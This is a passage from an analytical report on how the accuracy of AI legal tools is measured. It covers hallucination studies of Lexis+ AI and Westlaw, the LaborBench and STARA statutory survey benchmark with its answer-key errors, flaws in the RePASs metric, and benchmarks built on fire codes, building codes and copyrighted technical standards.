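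Testers can reduce this risk by giving the judge an expert's answer and the full official text, including definitions and exceptions. Using several judges from different developers also helps limit the effect of any one judge's biases, such as a preference for its own writing. GPBAM's three judges were also among the models tested, and correcting for that preference lowered their scores by 1.6 to 2.7 points. But a panel can't correct an error that all its members make, and the leniency that Claude Opus 5 found appeared in the panel's median.

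High overall agreement can also hide a complete failure to detect small changes of wording. Suppose a test has 1,000 paraphrases, of which 200 contain obvious errors and 20 get the rule wrong by a single word, such as "may" in place of "shall". A judge that catches all 200 and misses all 20 agrees with a perfect expert 98 percent of the time. Its kappa is 0.94, which is higher than any figure in the Munich study.

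Testers could find out by planting one error in each of a set of paraphrases that experts accept as faithful, then counting how many the judge notices. The BLT benchmark's one-word swaps, such as "may" for "shall", would also work for testing a judge. Enguehard and colleagues added 20 deliberately wrong or partly wrong answers to one of their test sets because the models had made too few mistakes. LeMAJ's correctness scores correlated at 0.70 with the experts' on that set, but at only 0.26 on their other set, which had no added answers. Part of the difference may be that a test set with few errors gives a judge little chance to show that it recognizes them.

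## Does the provision support the answer, and is anything missing?

An answer can paraphrase a provision accurately but cite the wrong one, or omit another provision that changes the result. A cited text supports a claim if it shows that the claim is correct. An answer is complete if it includes every provision relevant to the question.

Section 1375 of California's Unemployment Insurance Code makes people repay benefits they should not have received, with three exceptions. Subsection (a) excuses a person who was not at fault and committed no fraud, if recovery would be "against equity and good conscience". Subsection (b) covers people who cooperate with an investigation that leads to a penalty or prosecution. Subsection (c) lets the state waive repayment if the employer induced, solicited or coerced the overpayment. Suppose someone asks when a worker can keep the money.

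| Answer | Supported? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Cites (a) alone and states it correctly | Yes | No, because it omits (b) and (c) |
| Cites all three, but claims that (c) covers an employer's clerical mistakes | No, because (c) requires inducement, solicitation or coercion | Yes |

A reader can check whether the cited provision supports the answer by reading the provision. Checking whether the answer is complete is much harder, because the reader has to know what else the law contains. Researchers have therefore measured support and completeness in different ways.

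### How *Hallucination-Free?* measured support

In late 2023 and early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters launched research tools that retrieve documents from the companies' own databases before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 questions about American law.

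| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Should a court dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case holds that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in a named case? |

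The researchers registered the questions publicly on March 22, 2024, before running the test, so they could not later pick the ones the tools failed. They tested Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI by April 22, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4, which answered without looking up sources.

Legally trained graders first decided whether each answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal. If it was correct, they checked whether its citations supported its main claims, which the researchers call grounding. The two judgments combine as follows:

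| Statement of the law | Citation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Supports it | Accurate |
| Correct | Missing | Incomplete |
| Correct | Does not support it | Hallucinated |
| Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
| None (refusal) | Not graded | Incomplete |

For example, an answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, but a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A fourth person independently graded 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4 percent of them (kappa 0.77).

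"Incomplete" has a special meaning in this study, where an accurate answer counted as correct even if it addressed only part of the question. The study therefore measures correctness and support but provides little evidence about missing provisions.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
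| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4's hallucination rate was 43 percent, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval from a legal database therefore seems to help, but it did not come close to eliminating errors.

Ask Practical Law AI has the same overall hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it so often gave incomplete answers. Excluding those, its rate was about 46 percent, compared with 44 percent for Westlaw and 21 percent for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, so they had more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at the same rate per word, its overall hallucination rate would have been about 26 percent. On this rough estimate, length explains a little over half of the gap between the two tools' overall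 rates.

### Real authorities that do not support the claim

Most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe involve real authorities, so a check for fabricated authority would miss them. Three concern legislation or court rules:

- Ask Practical Law AI stated that a dying person's words could be admissible in any kind of case under Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(2). The rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases.
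- Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force. It cited *Byrd v. State*, the decision that struck the law down.
- Westlaw's tool attributed a paragraph about deadlines to Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The rule exists, but the paragraph does not.

The researchers compared the retrieved documents with the answers to work out what had probably gone wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20 percent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 percent of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant documents but misread them, so a better search engine alone would not have fixed most of its errors.

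Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect the software suppressed citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law but left the sentences that relied on them. If so, a safeguard against bad citations removed the reader's best way to spot a false claim.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters objected in *AI on Trial* that it had not built Ask Practical Law AI for research into statutes and cases. The tool draws only on the company's practice guides, and its designers meant it to decline other questions. This is a good explanation for its many refusals, but not for its wrong answers.

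Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawSites that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool (*Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). The company provided access around the time of publication and predicted positive results. When the researchers tested the Westlaw tool, it hallucinated about twice as often as the tool Thomson Reuters had called unsuitable.

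LexisNexis objected to the definition, and its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, said the researchers had taken "a wider position" on what counts as a hallucination. By "linked" citations, the company meant that users could open the cited document. Magesh and colleagues reply that, by this standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would be hallucination-free. They have the better argument, because lawyers need a citation that both exists and supports the point. Lexis+ AI attributed a real 2010 case to Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge.

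*How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, August 2024) recommended the words "errors" and "inaccuracies" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. Mike Dahn, then head of Westlaw product management, had made the "nearly zero" claim. His wording is clearer, and the distinction shows how a product could have almost no hallucinations in the narrow sense and still be wrong fairly often.

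LexisNexis also said that an upgrade in late April 2024 had addressed many of the problems. The researchers accept that their results don't cover the upgraded version. Pfeifer told Artificial Lawyer (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024) that the company's own analysis suggested a much lower hallucination rate, but gave no figure.

In Thomson Reuters' own tests on hundreds of customers' questions, AI-Assisted Research was about 90 percent accurate, which still means about one inaccurate answer in ten. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues respond that they were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem, not estimating the error rate in everyday use, and that only the companies know what customers ask. Both results may be right for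 the questions tested, but outsiders can't check the 90 percent figure without the questions and answers.

### Tests since 2024

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the 2024 results because the products have changed. It also cites *Farris*, in which a lawyer relied on CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025, and filed false quotations. Such errors were therefore still reaching courts, but one brief can't show how common they are.

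Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published a larger comparison in October 2025. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the company tested ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions about US law. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Counsel Stack did best overall and that both the legal products and ChatGPT were more accurate than the lawyers.

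Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. vLex, another large company, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark did not suit enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) also reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If companies can withdraw after they see their scores, the published results will tend to overstate how well the remaining products perform.

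Thomson Reuters has since built its own benchmark. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, August 2026) describes how experienced attorneys reviewed the company's CoCounsel Legal product on 50 complex tasks. Tests like this can help a company improve its product, but they can't replace independent tests.

### A fifty-state test of completeness

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, presented in March 2026, Stanford researchers Afane, Hariri and colleagues tested newer Westlaw and LexisNexis tools for statutory surveys, which compare the law on one topic across all fifty states. A survey that misses a state's rule is incomplete, even if everything in it is true.

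The 2026 study used LaborBench, a benchmark that Hariri and Ho introduced in 2025. It covers unemployment insurance, which each state runs under its own statutes. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months each year comparing these laws in about 200 pages of tables, and LaborBench's questions and answers come from entries in those tables. The study used 1,647 yes-or-no questions of 40 types, such as whether Alabama can deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits.

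The researchers tested Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys, the survey tool in Lexis+ AI, and the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a system that a Stanford team had developed. STARA works through a state's code in five steps:

1. Software splits the code into separate provisions and records where each one sits in the hierarchy of sections and subsections.
2. It annotates each provision with the definitions, cross-referenced provisions and parent provisions needed to understand it.
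3. An optional keyword filter discards provisions that look irrelevant, which saves computing time.
4. A language model reads each remaining provision with its annotations and decides whether it is relevant to the question.
5. The system answers yes or no, with reasons and a citation.

Utah's law on overpayments shows why the annotations matter. Section 35A-3-603(1) requires people to return an overpayment regardless of fault. Subsection (5)(b) bars the state from recovering its legal fees if its own administrative error caused the overpayment. A model given only that sentence might misinterpret it as a waiver of the debt.

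The keyword filter saves time but can make the survey less complete. For each group of five question types, the researchers wrote a filter that required one general term, such as "unemployment", and one specific term. The specific terms for waivers include "waiv", "absolve" and "cancel". A provision that used "forgive" would get through only if it also contained a term on the list. Even with the filters, STARA took days to run the full benchmark, while the two companies advertise surveys that take minutes.

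### Two opposite kinds of failure

The table shows results for each system and for the best ordinary retrieval system from the 2025 study. Precision and recall are for "yes" answers.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best retrieval system from 2025 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
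| STARA | 83% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| STARA, corrected answer key | 92% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Westlaw AI found nearly all the rules but also reported many that the answer key did not list, so a lawyer using it would have to discard about half of its positive findings. Lexis+ AI missed 71 percent of the rules, so a lawyer using it would have to redo most of the search.

On the food-stamp question, Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes for Alaska and cited four real provisions, none of which allows the deduction. They concern child support, arrangements between states, overpaid unemployment benefits and the collection of debts within the food-stamp program. Lexis+ AI missed Alabama, whose statute does allow the deduction.

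An AI tool can correctly answer "yes" but cite a provision that doesn't support the answer. Lexis+ AI listed three states on the same question, and Afane and colleagues count all three as correct. But for New Hampshire, the tool cited a section on self-employment assistance and added that the section does not explicitly address such deductions. LaborBench's scores don't reflect this kind of error, because they depend only on the yes or no.

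The comparison was also uneven. Lexis+ AI accepted up to 5,000 characters, enough for the full question and background, but Westlaw AI accepted only 300. For a question on farm workers, STARA and Lexis+ AI received more than 1,500 characters of explanation that would not fit in Westlaw AI's input box. The limit is a weakness of the product, but because of it, Westlaw AI's score doesn't measure how well the underlying model reads statutes.

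In one example in the paper's appendix, the researchers asked STARA and Lexis+ AI whether a state has special provisions on alcohol and drugs, but the prompt listed for Westlaw AI is about which employers count in cases of gross misconduct. This may only be a mistake in the appendix, but if the researchers used that prompt, Westlaw AI was answering a different question from the other two.

Lexis+ AI may also do better on narrower requests. On 24 questions about workers excluded from unemployment insurance, its accuracy was 66 percent when it surveyed all the states at once and 83 percent when it covered three states at a time. Half of its answers differed between the two modes.

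### The errors in the answer key

STARA answered "yes" to 181 questions for which the answer key had "no". The researchers checked the state codes and found that STARA was right on 135 of these, where the Labor Department's lawyers had missed the provisions. Of the other 46 answers, 44 were reasoning errors and two cited the wrong state's law.

The answer key listed ten states with programs that let unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. STARA found nine of them and also identified California, Maryland, Minnesota, Vermont and Washington. The largest group of omissions concerned waivers of overpayments, including California's section 1375. The Labor Department's tables listed only a financial hardship waiver for California, omitting the exceptions for fairness and for pressure from an employer. Michigan had the most omissions, nine in 31 questions.

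Afane and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gaps. States use different terms for the same idea, and a rule can be hidden in a definition or cross-reference. A keyword search may miss unusual wording, and there are fifty codes to read. An answer key can therefore be wrong when it is written, and it can also go out of date later.

The 135 omissions amount to 8.2 percent of the questions, so a perfect system would have scored only about 92 percent against the original answer key. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83 to 92 percent. The two 92 percent figures match by coincidence, since STARA still made other mistakes after the correction.

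Some of the remaining errors depend on how one reads the question. Michigan's code still contains a method of calculating benefits for claims before October 2000. STARA answered yes when asked whether Michigan uses that method, and the researchers marked this as an error, although the prompt did not say whether to include expired rules. The answer key also includes some rules that exist only in regulations or agency policy, as in Utah, Oregon and Nevada. STARA could not have found these because it searched only statutes.

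### Was it fair to correct the key for one system?

The researchers gave practical reasons for auditing only STARA's answers. Westlaw AI had 596 apparent false positives, too many to check by hand, while Lexis+ AI had only 97, many of which overlapped with STARA's. They did check all three systems on three types of question. Seven of STARA's nine apparent false positives turned out to be real provisions, as did three of Lexis+ AI's eight and five of Westlaw AI's 47. This suggests that most of Westlaw AI's apparent false positives were indeed mistakes.

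Those are good reasons not to review every answer from the commercial tools, but the researchers could still have rescored the tools on the 135 questions they had already corrected, which would have required no more legal research. As published, STARA's 92 percent comes from a different answer key than Westlaw AI's 58 percent and Lexis+ AI's 64 percent, so those two scores should be compared with STARA's original 83 percent.

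Rescoring would not have changed the ranking. If Westlaw AI had answered yes on all 135 questions, its accuracy would have risen to about 66 percent. Lexis+ AI could have reached at most about 68 percent and might have lost points, because it seldom answered yes.

The mixture of keys probably does affect another of the paper's findings. Afane and colleagues report that both commercial tools had a lower F1 than a program that always answers yes. To check this, we can work out the share of questions with "yes" in the key, *s*, from a system's other scores:

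s = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision)

For Westlaw AI, this gives 0.42 ÷ 1.00, or 42 percent, and the other uncorrected rows give almost the same result. A program that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.59, below Westlaw AI's 0.64. The paper's table gives the program an F1 of 0.67, which would require half the answers in the key to be yes. That is about the share after the 135 corrections, so the researchers seem to have scored the program with the corrected key and the commercial tools with the original one. Lexis+ AI's F1 of 0.41 is below both figures for the program. Westlaw AI's accuracy was still poor, since a program that always answered no would also have scored about 58 percent on the original key.

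The audit may also flatter STARA slightly, because the researchers did not systematically recheck the questions on which STARA and the Labor Department both answered no. If both had missed a provision, STARA still got credit for the answer. A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a rough idea of how many such provisions there are. If the two searches were independent:

missed by both ≈ found only by the lawyers × found only by STARA ÷ found by both

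The lawyers alone found 69 provisions, STARA alone found 135, and both found about 620, which gives an estimate of 15 that both missed. The true number is probably higher, because unusual wording can hide a provision from both a lawyer's search and a keyword filter. But it would have to be several times higher to lower STARA's score by even a few points.

The reviewers also had a stake in the result, since Ho helped develop both STARA and LaborBench. Some of their decisions required judgment, such as counting a Minnesota training program as "functionally equivalent" to self-employment assistance. In one appendix example, the text printed as a Colorado provision does not match the subsection being discussed. Other researchers can still check the findings against the state codes, which is an advantage over Thomson Reuters' unpublished tests.

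A fairer audit would pool the disputed answers from every system and hide their sources from reviewers. The reviewers would also check a random sample of undisputed answers, then score every system against the same corrected key. Even a sample of Westlaw AI's remaining false positives could be worth checking, because Westlaw AI had higher recall than STARA on the original key and may have found provisions that both STARA and the government's lawyers missed.

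## Regulations and technical standards as the reference text

Some of the rules that STARA missed are in regulations, not statutes. Statutes often set a general duty and leave the figures and test methods to a regulation, which may leave them to a technical standard. Someone who asks how much noise a factory may make usually needs one of these lower-level texts.

### How regulations differ from statutes

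South Korea's fire-safety law consists of an act, an enforcement decree, an enforcement rule and a technical standard. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question often resembles the wording of the act, while the number that answers it is in the standard. About 2 percent of the provisions collected for the paper contain tables or formulas that the government's website stores as images, which a text search can't read.

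Duties are also spread over many passages. In *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026), the easiest questions require an average of 1.31 rules to answer, and the hardest require 6.11. The links between rules can be unclear even to experts. When annotators labelled regulations for *ComplianceNLP* (2026), they agreed least about which provisions cross-references referred to (kappa 0.78), mainly because some references did not name one.

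Governments also issue far more regulations than statutes. Thailand's parliament has published 1,031 Acts since 2002, while Akarajaradwong and colleagues count 7,739 royal decrees and ministerial regulations over the same period.

### A table, a footnote and a definition

Suppose a factory worker spends three hours a day beside a machine at 95 decibels and three hours beside another at 92. Is that within the US limit? The answer is in 29 CFR 1910.95, a rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, but in three different places:

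1. Table G-16 allows four hours a day at 95 decibels and six hours at 92. Each period is within its own limit.
2. A footnote to the table explains how to combine periods at different levels. Divide the time spent at each level by the time allowed, then add the results: 3 ÷ 4 + 3 ÷ 6 = 1.25. Anything above 1 is over the limit.
3. Appendix I defines "sound level" as an A-weighted measurement, which adjusts for how people hear different pitches. The meter must use its slow setting, as specified in a 1971 standard from the American National Standards Institute.

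The worker's exposure is therefore over the limit, provided it was measured in the required way. A system that retrieves only the table would reach the opposite conclusion and support it with a real citation and correct figures.

### Binding rules and guidance

The noise footnote determines how the table's limits apply, even though it uses the word "should". The US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, labels its guidance documents as nonbinding and explains that "should" in them means recommended, not required. An answer that changes "should" to "must" when describing this guidance states a requirement that the guidance does not impose.

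Some documents set out detailed rules but also allow alternatives. Hong Kong's fire code, a code of practice, for example, accepts other designs if engineers can show that they are equally safe. A paraphrase that omits this option makes the code sound stricter than it is.

Annotators for *ComplianceNLP* sorted sentences into obligations, permissions, prohibitions and recommendations, and agreed closely (kappa 0.89). But "must" in a draft regulation is not legally binding, so a test also needs to record the status of the whole document. *RegExtract* (2026), a benchmark of rules on the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, records whether each text is a proposal, a bill or a law. It also records the document's date separately from the date each rule takes effect.

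An answer key can also include guidance. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) tests AI-written tax software on six scenarios based on Internal Revenue Service publications. These publications explain tax law to the public but are not law, so a key based on them repeats any simplification they contain.

### How ObliQA was built

ObliQA has 27,869 questions about the financial rules of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own regulator. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RIRAG*, built it from 40 documents containing 640,000 words. Converting the documents to a common format took more than 300 hours of work. The researchers then made the questions in three steps:

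1. They selected passages containing obligations, either singly or in groups on the same topic.
2. GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions that a company's compliance officer might ask about those passages.
3. A small entailment model compared each passage with its question, and the researchers dropped passages that appeared to contradict it.

About three quarters of the questions rely on a single passage. Experts from the regulator reviewed 991 questions and found all of them realistic. Of the 1,847 passages attached to those questions, they marked 87 percent as relevant and another 9 percent as relevant but not directly answering the question.

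This review shows that most of the listed passages belong in the answer key, but it does not show that the key is complete. The questions were based on passages chosen in advance, so the key could easily omit another rule on the same subject. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that passages similar to the listed one were often valid answers too.

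### The RePASs score

Gokhan and colleagues score answers with RePASs, which needs no model answer. It compares the answer with the source passages, sentence by sentence, using entailment models like those that testers use to judge paraphrases. It has three parts:

- Entailment (*E*) is the average, over the answer's sentences, of the highest probability that some source sentence supports the sentence.
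- Contradiction (*C*) is the same average for the probability that some source sentence contradicts it.
- Obligation coverage (*OC*) is the share of obligations in the passages that at least one sentence of the answer entails with a probability above 0.7.

RePASs = (*E* − *C* + *OC* + 1) ÷ 3

The sum *E* − *C* + *OC* ranges from −1 to 2, so adding 1 and dividing by 3 gives a score between 0 and 1. GPT-4 Turbo's better result in 2024 was (0.320 − 0.131 + 0.222 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.470. This score is less impressive than it looks, because an irrelevant answer that the passages neither support nor contradict scores 0.33.

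Experts' answers scored 0.810, which Gokhan and colleagues take as a sign that the score agrees with expert judgment. But a test on good answers alone can't show that bad answers score lower. The experts' contradiction score was 0.33, more than twice GPT-4 Turbo's. Experts are unlikely to have contradicted the rules that often, so the entailment model probably flagged contradictions that were not there.

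### High scores for poor answers

A 2025 competition used RePASs to rank systems on 446 unpublished questions. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) describes an entry that copied the obligations from the retrieved passages and joined them together. It scored 0.947, above the 0.859 listed for human experts, although its answers often didn't address the question directly. When GPT-4o-mini turned the same obligations into replies to the question, the score fell to 0.562. The team's best system for writing readable answers scored 0.639.

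In September 2026, Deußer and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, small enough for a bank to run on its own computers. Two of the models also answered without any source text, and the researchers scored those answers against passages the models had never seen.

| Model and condition | Entailment | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
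| Qwen2.5-7B, with retrieval | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Teuken-7B, from memory | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
| Teuken-7B, with retrieval | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |

The answers from memory cited nothing and misstated obligations, yet scored only 0.011 lower. Vague statements rarely contradict a specific rule, and some sentence in the passages will usually support them. Coverage is the only part of the score that differs clearly between the two conditions. The memory runs included fewer questions (132 and 89, against 150), but that is unlikely to explain why the totals are so similar.

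DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B with retrieval had the highest score in the study, 0.735. It covered 88 percent of the obligations, but its entailment score was only 0.693 and its contradiction score was 0.365. A compliance officer might well prefer a shorter answer with fewer errors.

Deußer and colleagues also found that ObliQA's published training and test questions come from overlapping sets of documents, so a system's training may have included passages that answer test questions. They split the questions again by document, which means their results are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new split, their search system ranked the right passage in its top ten 77 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for keyword search. This is stronger evidence of progress than the RePASs scores because it doesn't depend on an entailment model.

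### SearchFireSafety and the missing definition

Chae and colleagues built SearchFireSafety from 131 Korean laws and regulations as they stood on April 30, 2025. They fixed the date because a 2022 reform had split the old fire code in two, and search engines still often ranked the outdated pages first. In their audit, Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that the benchmark has a snapshot date but doesn't record which version of the law each answer is based on.

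One question concerns a floor of 1,015 square metres with an open-air corridor. A floor counts as "windowless", and may need extra equipment such as sprinklers, if its openings total no more than one thirtieth of its floor area. The fire-safety decree takes its definition of floor area from a decree under the Building Act, under which area is measured to the centrelines of walls and columns. Suppose the corridor takes up 115 square metres and the openings total 32. The floor is windowless if the corridor counts, because the threshold is then 33.8 square metres, but not if the corridor is excluded, which lowers the threshold to 30.

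The benchmark has 876 real questions that Korea's National Fire Agency answered, with the provisions its officers cited. Keyword search found 23 percent of those provisions in its top ten results, and the best method based on meaning found 54 percent. Following the citations between provisions raised the best method's result only to 55 percent, but raised a weaker search model's from 49 to 53 percent.

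GPT-4o wrote another 3,395 multiple-choice questions, each of which can be answered only by reading two linked provisions together. The researchers gave models no text, both provisions, or only the first provision. When models saw only the first, the correct choice was that the question could not be answered. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No text | Both provisions | First provision only |
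|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67 | 85 | 72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 86 | 54 |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58 | 82 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56 | 79 | 51 |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65 | 84 | 43 |

Chae and colleagues treat the failures in the last column as hallucinations, but some of those answers may have been legally correct. The models answered more than half the questions correctly without any text, so they could sometimes supply the missing definition from memory and still be marked wrong. The column therefore measures whether a model uses only the supplied text, rather than how often it misstates the law. That matters to a reader who wants to trace the answer. Further training on legal texts made both Qwen models more accurate when given both provisions but worse at declining to answer.

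The documents often answer only part of a real question. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) includes 13 such questions among its 200, and a correct answer to one of these has to separate what the documents support from what they don't.

### Building codes

*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation in the Hong Kong AEC Industry* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Hong Kong's fire code with 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and local architects and a fire engineer checked them. Twelve models answered without being given the code. Multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 66 percent for DeepSeek-7B to 90 percent for Grok-4, which may have searched the web. Naming Hong Kong in the prompt helped in 12 of 14 configurations, presumably because fire rules differ from place to place.

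Open answers were harder than multiple choice. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86 percent on multiple choice, but experts gave its open answers an average of 66 out of 100 for accuracy. GPT-4.1 averaged 58 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57. The marking scheme gives partial credit, so these averages are not the share of answers that were right. An answer that cites a real but irrelevant clause still gets 80, one that omits critical information gets 60, and one with invented content gets 30.

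Qiu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the experts' accuracy marks and ROUGE or the other automatic scores they tried. They left out 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts disagreed too much. They note that even the government's Buildings Department can interpret the same provision in different ways.

Tables cause separate problems. *Table Comprehension in Building Codes using Vision Language Models and Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models on images of pages from Canada's National Building Code. The models answered 19 to 42 percent of 100 questions correctly, and did worse when GPT-4.1 first converted the tables to text. One question asked for a house's hot-water use at 11 a.m. The correct answer was 11.9 litres an hour, but two models gave 23.7, the figure for 10 a.m. in the next column. Training on 400 examples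 raised the best model from 42 to 48 percent and another from 20 to 41 percent.

The answer key also has a problem with tables. One question asks for the minimum length of nails for fixing certain boards, and the key gives 51 mm. But the table's heading limits that figure to places with low wind pressure and limited earthquake shaking. The question mentions neither condition, so the answer matches the table but could be wrong for a particular house.

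### Thin evidence on US federal regulations

Several recent studies use US federal rules, but they test other skills or have very small samples. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) compares two search methods on the Code of Federal Regulations with 20 questions, so one answer changes the score by five percentage points. *LLM based Knowledge Graph Approach to Automating Medical Device Regulatory Compliance* (2026) covers classifying medical devices by risk and finding the clauses of title 21 that apply to them. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) uses Treasury regulations and tax rulings, but only the portions that experimenters had already selected as relevant.

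*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) measures whether models format citations correctly. Across the models tested, 39.3 percent of citations to regulations and similar administrative sources were formatted correctly, compared with 60.2 percent for printed federal statutes. A badly formatted citation can still lead to the right rule, so these figures don't show how well models know the regulations.

None of these studies measures how accurately current models quote or paraphrase the Code of Federal Regulations. A test like the German one, which used 200 recited provisions, would be fairly easy to build because the Code's text is free and in the public domain.

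### Standards that become law

Technical standards are harder to use as a reference text because private bodies own many of them. Incorporation by reference makes such a standard part of a regulation without reprinting it. Under 5 U.S.C. § 552(a), the standard counts as published if it is reasonably available to the people affected and the Director of the Federal Register approves. It doesn't have to be free to be reasonably available. Some publishers let people read incorporated standards online but block copying and printing.

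When a federal regulation incorporates a standard by reference, 1 CFR 51.1 limits the incorporation to the approved edition, so a later revision has no legal force until the agency amends its regulation. In April 2024, the US toy safety rule, 16 CFR part 1250, moved from the 2017 edition of the standard ASTM F963 to the 2023 edition. For several months before that, the newest edition on sale was not the one the law required, and a model that relied on it would have used the wrong version.

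### Two rulings on access

Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit, posts standards that have become law so that anyone can read them. In 2013, ASTM International and two other standards bodies sued it for copyright infringement. In 2022, a federal district court in Washington ruled that the nonprofit could post 184 of the 217 standards it considered in full and one in part. The nonprofit could not post the other 32 because the law had not incorporated the versions the group had posted.

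In *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that the nonprofit's noncommercial posting of the incorporated standards was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court reasoned that the nonprofit was informing people about the law and needed to copy a whole standard if the whole standard was law. It found the evidence of lost sales inconclusive, partly because the publishers had since updated all the standards at issue. It did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

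The European Union's case began when Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a product that meets one is presumed to comply with the matching requirements of EU law. The Commission refused to release the four standards, in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

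On March 5, 2024, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal in Case C-588/21 P. It held that these standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The judgment concerns only access, and the EU's access regulation leaves copyright rules in place, so a person who receives a standard may still not be free to republish it.

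### Who can build, publish and check a test

A standards body could build a verbatim test from its own texts, and so could anyone who buys copies, if the licence allows it. A tester can check a few quotations by hand on a website that blocks copying, but cannot run thousands of automatic comparisons that way. The tester also needs the edition that the law names, which the publisher may have replaced years ago.

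Publishing the test is riskier. An American nonprofit that releases the full text of standards incorporated into law has a strong precedent in the D.C. Circuit, but other federal circuits don't have to follow it. A company selling a benchmark has less protection, and the ruling doesn't cover standards that no law has incorporated. Testers could instead publish the questions, the clause numbers, the edition and a digital fingerprint of each official passage. Anyone with a licensed copy could then check that their wording matches, provided everyone cleans up spacing and line breaks in the same way, but people without a copy would have to trust the tester.

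The tests of building and fire rules described above avoid these problems by using texts that are free to read online. Internet standards are also free, which made it possible to test citations to them, as the next section describes. No published study appears to measure how accurately models quote standards that are sold, or how often they cite the latest edition when the law requires an older one. Refusals would complicate such a test, because a model may refuse to reproduce a copyrighted text that it could quote accurately.

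## Can software check citations and quotations?

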